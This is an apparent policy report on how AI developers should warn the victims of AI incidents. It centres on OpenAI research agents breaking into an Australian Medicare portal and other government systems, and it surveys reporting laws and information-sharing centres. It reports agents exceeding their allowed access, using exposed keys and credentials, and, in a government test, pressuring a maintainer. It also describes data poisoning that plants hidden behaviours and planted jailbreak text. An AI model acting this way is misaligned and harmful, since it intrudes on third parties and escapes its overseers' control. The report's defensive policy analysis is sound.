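The publication date is the easiest to find but the least useful to a victim. Anthropic published at least three months after the earliest break-in, but it may have told the three organisations long before that, or only shortly before. The date also doesn't establish whether Anthropic was slow to detect the break-ins or to disclose them. According to a news agency report carried by CNA in November, such incidents are generally disclosed weeks or months after they happen, in some cases only after independent researchers have discovered them.

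The two OpenAI cases are more informative because all four dates are known. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it realised what its agents had done, but Hugging Face was already looking for an intruder. Services Australia was not looking for one, so nobody was pressing OpenAI, and it took longer to make contact.

Slow detection caused about two thirds of the Medicare delay. Even if OpenAI had emailed the day after it recorded the incident, the agency would have waited 55 days. If an alarm had gone off during the break-in, the agency would have heard in mid-July, even with OpenAI taking the same 29 days to write. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the activity and paged someone immediately, and it has cut these research runs off from the live internet. The Australian agency's systems did not notice the intruder either. Albanese promised that investigators would look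 into this too, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The delay in notification was shorter than the delay in detection but is harder to excuse, because sending an email is much easier than finding one bad run among what OpenAI called billions. For 34 days, from 12 August until the agency took the portal offline, OpenAI knew of an open way into a government server that anybody else might also find. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said in November that AI had cut the usual time between the detection of a flaw and its exploitation from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Even if his figure is much too low for an obscure statistics portal, a month's delay put the agency's server at risk.

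In a test run by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, an agent put pressure on a real software maintainer, someone who looks after a program that other people use. A maintainer in that position notices the unwelcome messages immediately, but may not know that a machine is sending them or that a government is running it. He needs to be told who is responsible and that the pressure will stop. The laws discussed next would not help him, because their duties on AI incidents apply to developers, not government testers.

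### Four sets of deadlines

Two American states and the European Union require AI developers to report certain incidents. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) would instead place the reporting duty on victims. CISA proposed detailed rules under the act in April 2024, and the duty begins only when CISA finalizes them.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality |
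|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident", which in most cases requires death, injury or a catastrophe | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the urgent case, a suitable authority such as the police | Reports are exempt from public records requests; the state publishes anonymous summaries |
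| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Broadly as in California |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incidents, including a serious cyber security breach involving the model | 5 days after the developer learns of its model's involvement; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
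| CIRCIA, pending | A substantial cyber incident at an operator of critical infrastructure | 72 hours after the operator reasonably believes it has happened; 24 hours after it pays a ransom | CISA | Exempt from freedom of information requests; regulators may not bring a case on the strength of the report alone |

California defines "critical safety incident" more narrowly than the phrase suggests. The definition covers the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control over a model only if somebody dies or is injured as a result. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. Finally, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls, even if nobody is injured. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed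 to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The EU code has a much more suitable category, cyberattacks, with a five-day reporting deadline. The five days start once a developer reasonably suspects that its model was involved. Developers sign the code voluntarily to show that they meet the EU AI Act's binding duty to report serious incidents without undue delay.

### The same deadlines on the Medicare calendar

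Suppose that each rule had covered the Medicare break-in, and that OpenAI's clock had started on 12 August:

| Rule | Latest date for a report | Would it really have applied? | Would Services Australia have heard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 27 August | Almost certainly not, as nobody was hurt | Only if officials passed the report on |
| RAISE Act | 15 August | No; it was not in force, and the harm was too small | Only if officials passed the report on |
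| EU code | 17 August | Doubtful; the model was unreleased, the victim was outside the EU and the harm was limited | Only if officials passed the report on |
| CIRCIA | 18 September | No; the victim was Australian and the impact was low | It would have been the one filing the report |

Under New York's deadline, a report would have been due 26 days before OpenAI's email. But it would have gone to a financial regulator in New York, while the flaw was on a server in Australia. None of the three rules for developers requires a company to tell the organisation that its model broke into. California's law lets the state send a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not list foreign health insurers. The US government could perhaps have told the Australian government, but the warning would then have passed through three governments, when a single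 email could have delivered it directly.

CIRCIA fails for another reason. Its deadline runs from when the victim reasonably believes that an incident has happened. For Services Australia, that was 15 September, when its testers confirmed the flaw, or arguably the 11th, when staff first read the email. Such a rule helps a government learn about attacks that companies have noticed, but it doesn't help victims who are unaware of an attack, and AI agents seem quite good at attacking without the victim noticing.

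Each of these deadlines also starts only when someone discovers the incident, so none of them covers the 54 days before 12 August. A legislator who wanted to shorten that period would have to require monitoring, because otherwise a company that never looked would have nothing to report, as under the Chip Security Act. OpenAI did look, and what it found has embarrassed it in more than one country.

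The verb that a law uses to start the clock also matters. OpenAI said it spent the 29 days validating the facts. If the clock starts when the developer "determines" that an incident has occurred, a company could argue that it had determined nothing until it finished validating. That argument is harder to make if the law says "discovers", and hardest under the EU code, which requires only reasonable suspicion.

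### Candid warnings and legal filings

The main objection to mandatory reporting comes from the Frontier Model Forum, which argues that it will make companies more guarded with one another. When a warning could become evidence against a company, its lawyers review it first and remove anything that might be used that way. The resulting warning is accurate, but it is late and of little use.

This argument has some merit, but the Medicare case is poor evidence for it. OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose, yet its warning was still late and cautious. The Guardian has reported that the company used AI to help write the warning, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The victim also went to its lawyer before raising the matter with OpenAI. A duty to report can only make an exchange less frank if it would otherwise have been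 frank. Engineers at rival developers may well speak frankly with each other, but a developer and a foreign agency that has never thought about it probably don't.

A stronger objection is that a legal duty to notify does not make organisations do it quickly. Australian law requires organisations, including Services Australia, to notify the privacy commissioner of serious breaches of personal data as soon as practicable, after an assessment that should normally take no more than 30 days. An audit covered by iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* found that the agency notified the commissioner of 165 such breaches between the financial years 2018–19 and 2024–25, and that 117 of the notices came 50 or more days after it had learned of the breach. OpenAI's 29 days were shorter. The comparison is not exact, because these notices went to a regulator and concerned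 personal data. But it suggests that "as soon as practicable" gives organisations too much room for delay, and that a deadline should be a number of hours or days.

The threat of prosecution can also delay notice to victims. In November the Australian government published 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the case. One is that officials consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm. Burke defended the idea by saying that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded." The researcher Toby Walsh wants the heads of AI companies to be criminally liable because he thinks they are too rich for fines to matter. Both may be right about deterrence, but a company that expects to be prosecuted will want its lawyers to finish their work before it tells the victim anything, and the extra weeks of delay harm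 the victim.

Another recommendation, intended to address this, is for the government to explore protection for developers and others who promptly report incidents and near misses, similar to Australia's existing "Limited Use" rules. Those rules restrict how officials may use the information an organisation gives the cyber agencies about an incident, so that asking for help does not become the basis of a regulator's case. They do not grant immunity, so the police or a regulator can still pursue the organisation with evidence they get elsewhere.

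It would help to treat the warning and the report as separate documents. The warning would go to the victim within a day or so of a reasonable suspicion. It would give the affected system and page, the times, the flaw if known, and a person to call back. The law could provide that sending it does not count as an admission. The report would go to the regulator later and cover causes and responsibilities, and lawyers could work on it until the deadline. On 12 August OpenAI probably had enough information for the warning, though evidently not for the report.

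Such a rule needs a threshold, because the Australian incidents in the same disclosure were not equally urgent. OpenAI's review identified four affected bodies, including Services Australia. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which publishes health statistics, agents tried and failed to get round access controls, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system. At a crime statistics office in New South Wales, a model got credentials from a public mapping tool and used them to obtain settings and logs. Services Australia needed a call that day, as did the Victorian department, at least so it could withdraw the key, and probably the New South Wales office. The institute could have waited for a monthly summary. If a law required immediate notice of all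 four incidents, and of every similar anomaly in billions of runs, the notices would fill inboxes that are checked only once a day.

### Plans in Canberra and Washington

The Australian review recommended only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". This creates no duty and sets no starting date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes, although some headlines in November said Australia was introducing mandatory reporting. Ministers went further than the review. Albanese said reporting would be mandatory, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027, with a new regulator that could impose large penalties on companies that fail to notify it "rapidly", as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown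 after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports. The government has not said how many hours or days "rapidly" means.

National standards due by the end of 2026 are supposed to set out how companies should give notice. This may be the most useful part of the plan, because with a named and staffed recipient, Services Australia would not have had to wait for its daily inbox check. But the published proposals are about notifying the government. In the Medicare case the government was also the victim, so notifying one meant notifying the other. If the next agent gets into a private hospital, the developer could inform the regulator on time and leave the hospital to find out from the regulator.

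At a discussion held by President Trump's AI task force on 12 November, Emil Michael, its vice chair and the Defense Department's head of technology, described progress on US national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. Members also considered how to encourage infrastructure companies to disclose flaws and attacks without fear of legal consequences. CNA's account is based on a statement from an administration spokesperson and includes no reporting deadline, recipient for the reports or draft text.

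The two halves of that discussion correspond to the two kinds of law above. Standards for developers, like the state laws, would apply to the party that first knows an agent has escaped. Protection for infrastructure companies, like CIRCIA, would apply to the party that is harmed. But even a bank that feels safe reporting attacks can't report one it doesn't know about. If the standards only require developers to inform the federal government, an American bank could end up like Services Australia in August, unaware of an intruder while a company in San Francisco is still checking the facts.

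## Three designs for a US sharing centre

OpenAI's email to Services Australia sat unread for a day and a half because nobody at the agency was expecting it. A permanent centre that knew both the developers and their potential victims could have passed the warning on by telephone. The United States has no such centre for AI. Its one working body, Gold Eagle, handles software flaws. The other two designs are still proposals. The AI-ISAC would be a sharing centre like those that banks and power companies already have. The fusion centre would bring intelligence officers and AI developers together to combine their evidence.

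| | Gold Eagle | AI-ISAC | Fusion centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Software flaws found with AI | Threats to and from AI systems | Classified intelligence on misuse, and developers' evidence of it |
| Who may join | Anyone can report a flaw; developers and infrastructure companies can take part voluntarily | Critical infrastructure companies; the developers' place is unsettled | AI developers and national security agencies |
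| Who runs it | The Treasury, with CISA and the Defense Department | The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), under the original plan | No host chosen |
| What a member gets back | A confirmed report, a priority and eventually a patch | Warnings, if it works like other ISACs | For developers, what to look for; for agencies, sightings |
| State in early December 2026 | Open since 14 July | No public sign of an opening | A proposal |

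### One flaw's route through Gold Eagle

Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, required the Treasury Secretary to set up the clearinghouse in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. It is meant to prevent duplicate software scans, confirm the flaws participants find, and get patches out in order of urgency.

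In an invented example, a bank has an AI model check an open-source program that converts invoices between formats. The model finds that a malformed invoice can make the program run an attacker's commands. The power company from the phishing example doesn't know that the billing system it bought from a supplier contains the same program.

The bank first has to work out where to submit its report, and public accounts differ. According to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, reports arrive through VINCE, an older web platform, and then go to Gold Eagle. Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, describes the reverse order, in which Gold Eagle sorts the reports and those that qualify become cases in VINCE. There are probably two places to submit. CISA tells people with ordinary reports to keep using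 VINCE, according to *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, and Gold Eagle takes AI findings in bulk. Both routes end in VINCE, which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute hosts and CISA sponsors. A reporter can stay anonymous by opening an account with an unidentifiable email address, but will then have a smaller part in the discussion.

To validate the report, an analyst or a program feeds the malformed invoice to a clean copy of the software and checks that the command runs. Jay Gazlay, who runs vulnerability management at CISA, insists on this. "I need to see proof," he told a conference on 28 October, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*.

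Suppose three other companies' models have found the same flaw that week. One company reports a crash, another a memory error, and the third a way to read files. The reports look unrelated, but the same line of code is behind all of them, so the volunteer who maintains the program should get one report instead of four. However, if one of the reports is really about a second flaw a few lines away, a careless merge could leave that flaw unfixed.

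The next steps follow CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, a procedure that predates Gold Eagle. Coordinators contact the maintainer, who writes a patch. Suppliers that have built the affected software into their own products, such as the billing company, can prepare updates at the same time. Users then get time to install the patch before CISA publishes an advisory and a CVE record, an entry in the public catalogue of flaws. If the maintainer doesn't answer or refuses a reasonable timetable, CISA may publish as early as 45 days after its first attempt at contact, even without a patch.

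That limit now looks generous. The security firm Mandiant said in March that patches were arriving an average of seven days after the first exploits, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Attackers can now use AI to write an exploit within minutes of learning about a flaw. An attacker who finds the invoice flaw independently could have more than six weeks to use it while the coordinators wait for a reply.

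Even after the patch comes out, the power company is protected only if its supplier passes the patch on and somebody installs it. Gazlay wants buyers to demand a list of each product's components, because without one the power company can't tell that the advisory applies to its billing system.

The bank gets a confirmed finding and can follow the case. The power company, on this account, gets an advisory that anyone can read, which gives it little reason to join. In July officials were still building a system to send affected companies details of flaws without leaking them, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. That system would be the main benefit of membership, because it could let the power company shield its billing system before the patch was ready. There is no public information on whether it works yet.

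### The doubts of August

The White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle as a way to receive and patch flaws "at a speed and scale never seen before". A month later, most of the specialists Cybersecurity Dive asked about it were unconvinced.

Katie Moussouris, who had read Amazon's report on Fable 5 for Anthropic, doubted that Gold Eagle could prevent much duplicate scanning. It can coordinate only its participants, and other researchers will still scan what they like and report directly to maintainers. She thought it was more realistic to aim to stop government agencies from duplicating one another's scans. Gold Eagle may also not have many participants. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* notes that the launch announcement did not name the open-source organisations or infrastructure companies involved.

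Her second worry was that the Carnegie Mellon team that handles VINCE cases does not have the money for enough analysts. Cybersecurity Dive's reporter concluded that reports might wait weeks or months. Moussouris points out on her company's website that fixing flaws is slower still. By her count, maintainers had patched only 97 of nearly 1,600 valid bugs that Anthropic had reported, or about 6 per cent. She took the number from a dashboard that she says Anthropic had stopped updating, so the real figure may have been higher. A clearinghouse that speeds up every step except patching will mostly give maintainers a longer queue.

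The clearinghouse could also be hacked, and a database of serious unpatched flaws would save an attacker the trouble of hacking a thousand software projects one by one. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* reports that intruders got into systems at the Treasury's financial crimes bureau in November. The breach is weak evidence about the clearinghouse, because nobody has linked it to Gold Eagle and VINCE runs at Carnegie Mellon. But it could still make a company reluctant to send the Treasury's new project details of an unpatched flaw in its own product.

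Several of the specialists objected to the Treasury's role. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, which gives the department some claim to the role, but Moussouris pointed out that researchers and software makers have trusted the Carnegie Mellon team for decades and already work with CISA. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the software firm Corridor, said the government did not need to step in at all, then recommended restaffing CISA to do the work. He seems to object less to a government role than to giving it to a new body after cutting CISA. Private projects were also multiplying. IBM and Red Hat had started Lightwell, the Linux Foundation had started Akrites, and the security firm Chainguard had started Athena. The bank in the example could reasonably have reported its flaw to any of them.

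Some of the same people saw a use for Gold Eagle. Dan Lorenc, who runs Chainguard, thought worries about false reports were out of date, because companies had become much better at weeding them out, but he wanted the government to tell people about a flaw and what to do about it. The government has an advantage here. It knows which industries foreign hackers are interested in, and so which of two equally bad flaws to fix first. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, expected the greatest benefit to go to small towns and utilities that can't look for flaws themselves. He was speaking to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. In the same article, Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration service, said that companies might hold back because it was unclear what legal protection they would have. (A White House official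 said at the launch that the effort depends on the 2015 Act, the subject of the next section.)

CISA had already answered one of these complaints in its fact sheet of 14 August, which described Gold Eagle as a supplement to private efforts and not a replacement for them. The closest thing to a reply on capacity is Gazlay's statement in October that the platform was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, with an AI system to sort them as they arrive. About 67,000 flaws had been published worldwide in 2026 by mid-September, according to IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, so CISA presumably expects many duplicates and false or trivial reports.

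The sorting system will have to handle most reports without an analyst. If 300,000 reports arrived in a year and each took an analyst half an hour, they would occupy about 85 people full-time. If the system could safely merge or discard nine in ten, nine people would be enough. Gazlay believes that "most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored", which is probably true at any given moment. But he also described how his team used an AI model to turn a fairly minor flaw, which could only make a service unavailable, into one that let an attacker run commands. Discarding the original report as minor would have been a mistake, and nothing would have prompted the system to check it again.

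The NSA helped set up the clearinghouse, so researchers may also wonder who else reads their reports. A US government committee decides whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for spying. CISA exempts flaws that outsiders report through its disclosure programme, and this exemption should cover the bank's. Flaws that the government's own scanners find are less clearly exempt, and there is no public statement on how Gold Eagle treats them.

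By early December there was still no public count of the flaws Gold Eagle had received, confirmed or helped to patch. Moussouris had asked in August for a baseline, without which "nobody will ever know if this helped". President Trump has since dismissed Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director who launched the clearinghouse, and replaced him with Kirsten Davies, formerly Unilever's head of cyber security, according to Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked*.

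### An AI-ISAC for whom?

Gold Eagle opened six weeks after the order that created it, but the AI-ISAC has taken much longer. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told DHS to set it up with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director, so that critical infrastructure companies could share information about AI threats. In February 2026 it was still a "pre-decisional" memo, which sets out options before anyone with authority has chosen one. No public record shows that it had opened by early December, more than 16 months after the plan. Gold Eagle started with an existing platform and an existing team at Carnegie Mellon. An ISAC needs members who trust it, and DHS would have had to recruit them while CISA was losing about a third of its staff.

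The IT-ISAC, the centre for technology companies, argues for using the existing centres instead, and there are good reasons to do so. The power company already belongs to the E-ISAC, whose staff know how a grid works. A fraudulent email is much the same problem for the company whether a criminal or a model wrote it. If there were a second centre, the duty officer would have to decide which one to call. If three power companies received the same email and didn't all call the same centre, neither centre would see that all three had received it. An existing centre could add two or three people who understand AI models for far less than a new centre would spend finding 1,900 members.

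This argument works better for AI attacks on ordinary companies than for attacks on the models themselves, which are the main concern of *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026). The paper is about secret tampering, such as training a coding model to write insecure software when it recognises an American customer. It cites Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes. It also describes how a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator left text in public code repositories, which DeepSeek then used as training data. The text later helped users get past the model's safeguards.

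If OpenAI found 250 such documents in a public repository, Google and Mistral might be about to train on the same files. A list of file fingerprints would let them remove the documents in an afternoon, but it would be no use to a power company. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers tampered training data, so OpenAI could use it to warn Google. Mistral and the NSA are not members, so they would not get the warning through the Forum, even though the NSA might recognise who planted the files.

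The Action Plan called for DHS to establish an AI-ISAC for critical infrastructure. Critics object that it leaves out the AI developers. Banerjee and Aarne also want DHS to establish an AI-ISAC, but theirs would link the leading developers with national security agencies. Someone who says they support an AI-ISAC could therefore mean either of two centres with very different members.

One proposal would bring the developers into the original plan without changing its wording. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that calls on the government to add AI to its list of critical infrastructure, with CISA as the lead agency. The developers would then be infrastructure companies and qualify for federal services that other sectors already get. But a centre with a dozen developers and several thousand banks, hospitals and utilities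 would still have two audiences. The developers would want file fingerprints and jailbreaks, while the hospitals would want to know which emails to block. Staff could run a separate group for each audience and share the few items that both can use, such as the names in the forty phishing emails.

### The fusion centre and the problem of secrets

Hersman made her proposal in July 2026, two weeks after the government lifted its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. She thinks cyber attacks are the wrong model for the next crisis because they are common and fairly predictable, and companies and governments have some practice sharing unclassified information about them. She is more concerned about biology. In a 2025 test, a leading model outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists. Hersman acknowledges that the test measured knowledge, and making a weapon takes much more than that. Attempted biological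 attacks are so rare that few people have seen one, and government and industry have no established way to share information about them.

Most of what is known about such attempts is classified. Suppose an intelligence agency learns from an informant that a foreign laboratory cannot get one step of a process to work. In the same month, an AI developer sees a customer, apparently a university researcher, ask for help with that step. The agency does not know that the laboratory is using an AI model, and the developer has hundreds of customers who ask similar questions for honest reasons. A fusion centre is meant to bring the two pieces of information together, so that the developer can look closely at one account and the agency has a lead.

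Clearances are the first obstacle. They are slow to get and closed to foreign staff, and even employees who have them cannot easily act on what they learn. Suppose a developer has five cleared employees and one of them hears about the laboratory in a secure room. She then has to search the company's records for something she may not mention to her colleagues, on a system where they can see her searches. The company would need a separate, secured system for such searches, or she would have to hide the real search among many others.

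Over-classification makes this worse. Releasing too much can end an official's career, while marking a harmless fact secret rarely has consequences. A single secret paragraph also makes the whole report secret. In the laboratory example, the real secret is the informant's identity. The developer needs only the name of the difficult step, which may be in any textbook. Agencies can deal with this by writing reports in two parts, the first containing the source and the second an unclassified description of what to look for. This takes extra work, which usually goes unrewarded.

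A fusion centre could help with both obstacles. If the developer's cleared employee worked in the same building as the agency's analyst, she could ask the analyst for an unclassified version on the spot and explain why she needed it. The E-ISAC's programme with the Department of Energy, which gave power companies early notice of Volt Typhoon, suggests that this can work. That programme had an easier task, though, because power companies supply data from their own networks, while an AI developer would be supplying its customers' conversations.

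Distrust is harder to fix through design. Hersman writes that trust is running low, especially after controls that looked "punitive and arbitrary" to the industry. A developer that reports misuse of its model gives the government evidence against its own product, and in June officials responded to such evidence with a 90-minute deadline. A federal centre could promise to keep its staff apart from enforcement, as the E-ISAC does. But the Commerce Department, which imposed the June controls, also houses CAISI, the government's main technical contact with the developers. The government distrusts developers too. An agency that suspects Chinese access to Mythos will hesitate to give Anthropic an informant's report.

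Hersman accepts that trust will be difficult to build and argues that the structures for sharing cannot exist without it. The proposal is somewhat circular, because the centre is supposed to create the trust it needs in order to open. A binding rule against restricting a developer's products on the basis of information it shares with the centre would help more than a new building. But the government is unlikely to accept such a rule without exceptions for real emergencies, and developers would remember that officials considered the situation in June an emergency.

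Hersman cites others who want something similar. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants the government to designate a "federal fusion point for AI risk information", and two other Washington research groups have called for officials to share more with developers. Designating an existing office would be quicker than founding a centre, though the office would come with its department's reputation.

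### What the field survey ranked

There is some evidence that specialists think information sharing is worth the effort. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. After initial interviews, 14 people refined and scored the options in a workshop, and seven other experts judged how hard each would be to carry out. "Advance information and incident sharing" came second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. It came sixth in cost-effectiveness, which compares importance with the effort required and with how much others are already doing.

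The drop from second to sixth fits the history of the AI-ISAC. Effort here includes both money and the difficulty of getting organisations to work together, which is nearly all a sharing centre does. Incident response plans, including playbooks, ranked third in cost-effectiveness, probably because one organisation can write a playbook without waiting for the others.

The ranking deserves only moderate weight. Only 14 people scored the items, so two or three changes of mind could have moved an item up or down. Some authors also work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits, or Watertight AI, which sells tools for monitoring AI agents, and both companies stand to gain from the recommendations. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and RAND, where several other authors work, had independent reviewers check for bias. The authors don't list information sharing among the recommendations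 that align with either company's business, so its rank is less suspect than that of auditing. The paper describes the field as of early 2026, so the experts probably scored the items before the Hugging Face breach, and might rate sharing higher now.

The survey treats sharing as a single item, so its results don't show which of the three designs to build, but its measure of cost-effectiveness still applies to them. Gold Eagle scores poorly on neglect, since at least three private projects were doing similar work by August. The fusion centre addresses the most neglected problem and would take the most effort. An AI-ISAC for developers lies between the two, and the cheapest version would be a staffed desk at the IT-ISAC with a short playbook and the telephone numbers of the other 27 members of the National Council of ISACs. A developer that found its agent inside a hospital's systems on a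 Sunday could call that desk, and the desk could call the hospitals' centre, without anyone needing a security clearance.

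## The US law that protects voluntary sharing

A developer that wants to warn an outsider about one of its customers will first ask its lawyers whether the customer can sue. In the United States the answer depends mostly on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act does not oblige anyone to share information or to warn a victim, but it removes some of the legal risk for companies that choose to. (Lawyers and journalists often call it "CISA 2015", which is easy to confuse with the agency.)

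### What the Act gives a company, and on what terms

A company that shares threat information under the Act gets four main protections:

| Protection | What it does | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Courts must dismiss lawsuits over the sharing or receipt of the information | It does not cover the incident that the information is about |
| Antitrust | Competitors may exchange threat information and help one another investigate | It does not permit boycotts or the exchange of prices or customer lists |
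| Public records | Agencies may not release the information under federal or state disclosure laws | It applies to what the government holds |
| Legal privilege | Giving the government a document does not waive lawyer-client confidentiality or trade secret protection | The text promises this only for sharing with the federal government |

For example, OpenAI could have relied on the Act to send Hugging Face the addresses its agents had used, but Hugging Face could still have sued over the break-in.

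A company can lose its protection from lawsuits by sharing information with the wrong recipient. Electronic reports to the government normally have to go through a channel that DHS runs. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, so a developer that emailed an indicator only to its usual contacts there would probably not be protected. The Act does not cover sharing with foreign governments, because the U.S. Code excludes any "foreign power" from the bodies with which a company may share. A foreign company can qualify as a recipient, but Services Australia is a government agency, so OpenAI's email to it could not have been protected.

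According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), to be protected a company must be sharing for a "cybersecurity purpose", meaning to protect a computer system from a threat or a flaw. It must also keep the information secure and, before sharing it, remove personal information that is not directly related to the threat. Government guidance on the Act gives the example of a phishing email. The sender's address, the subject line and the malicious link are directly related to the threat, but the names of the people targeted normally are not. In the power company example, the AI developer could therefore send the subject lines and the false supplier's name on Monday, but should probably leave out the forty employees' names. The power company would then have to warn its whole staff rather than only those forty.

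Under the U.S. Code, a company that receives an indicator may pass it on but must follow any lawful restriction the sender has placed on it. This arguably gives a TLP label some legal force it would not otherwise have.

### Six items and one definition

The Act protects "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures, such as a rule for detecting an attack. The legal meaning of "indicator" is much wider than an address or a file fingerprint. It covers information that is necessary to describe or identify:

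- an attacker's scouting of a system;
- a security vulnerability, a way to exploit one, or a way to defeat a security control;
- a trick that gets a legitimate user to let the attacker in;
- an attacker's remote control of a system;
- the harm that an incident has caused or could cause;
- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law forbids disclosing it.

Two related definitions narrow this list. A "cybersecurity threat" is an action on or through a computer system that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the security of a system or the information on it. An action that only breaks a consumer service's terms of use does not count. A "security control" is a measure that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. Congress wrote the Act almost seven years before ChatGPT came out, and the Act does not specifically address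 AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025).

Courts appear to have said little about how the definition applies to AI, so the answers here are readings of the text:

| Item | Covered? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile internet address | Yes | It identifies the attacker's server |
| Payment pattern across fake accounts | Yes for hacking; doubtful for distillation | What the accounts were for |
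| Prompt that defeats safeguards | Sometimes | What the safeguard protects |
| User's conversation | In part | Which passages are necessary to describe an attack |
| Test result showing a dangerous capability | Doubtful | Whether it describes a flaw or only an ability |
| Biology-related misuse attempt | Usually not | Whether the person also attacked a computer system |

Suppose 300 accounts pay with cards from the same stolen batch. If hackers use the accounts to break into companies, as in the 2025 espionage campaign, the pattern helps to identify an attack and the developer can share it. If a competitor uses them to collect the model's answers as training data (distillation), the developer has to argue that this harms the confidentiality of its system. The competitor would reply that it only broke the terms of use, and the two sides could then dispute whether a business contract counts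 as consumer terms. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, says the existing definitions could cover "a lot of what we need for AI", but he still wants Congress to add distillation.

The antitrust exemption has a similar gap. Even if the payment pattern counts as an indicator, a list of accounts to ban may fall under the exclusions for customer lists and boycotts. This probably explains why the Frontier Model Forum still wanted antitrust guidance while the Act was in force.

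A prompt that makes an AI agent hand over another customer's files defeats a security control in the ordinary sense, while one that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a bomb defeats a safeguard that protects the public rather than a computer system. Amazon's finding about Fable 5 falls between these cases, because the safeguard was meant to stop the model from helping people attack other companies' software. A company could reasonably argue that the Act covers the finding, but many lawyers would want more certainty.

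Test results raise a similar problem. If a model finds a flaw in a billing program, the developer can report the flaw under the Act as a security vulnerability. But the rate at which the model finds such flaws, say 40 attempts out of 100, describes the developer's own product, and nobody has attacked anything yet. Even if the Act protected this rate, it would be hard to use. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) that there are no widely accepted criteria for assessing a generative model's offensive or defensive capabilities.

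A person who asks a model how to grow a dangerous virus is not attacking a computer, so the Act does not protect a developer that reports the request. If the person used a stolen account, the Act would protect the developer only for sharing the evidence of the theft. Officials could still act on what the report revealed about the virus, because the Act lets the government use an indicator it receives to respond to a specific threat from a weapon of mass destruction.

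### When the evidence is a conversation

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 makes conversations harder to share than other information about a threat. Congress wrote it for email and remote data storage. It generally forbids companies that offer such services to the public from disclosing the contents of customers' communications to anyone. They may give account records, such as names and payment details, to another company, but they need a legal order or an exception to share these records with a government. Anthropic can therefore tell OpenAI who paid for a suspicious account more easily than it can tell the FBI.

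It is unclear whether the 1986 law covers chatbots. An email user writes to someone else through the provider, while a Claude user writes to a system that Anthropic runs. Anthropic might therefore count as the recipient, and recipients are allowed to disclose what people send them. A court might instead decide that Anthropic is storing or processing the text for its customer. Until a court settles the question, a careful company would assume that the law applies and look for an exception.

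A provider may disclose the contents of communications if the user has consented, perhaps in the terms of service. It may also disclose them where necessary to protect its own rights or property, which could help a developer whose model somebody is copying. That exception is a poor fit for the phishing campaign, because the property at risk belongs to the power company. A provider may also disclose contents to the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. A vague question about viruses is unlikely to qualify, but this exception could cover an advanced attempt to make a biological weapon, which the 2015 Act mostly leaves out.

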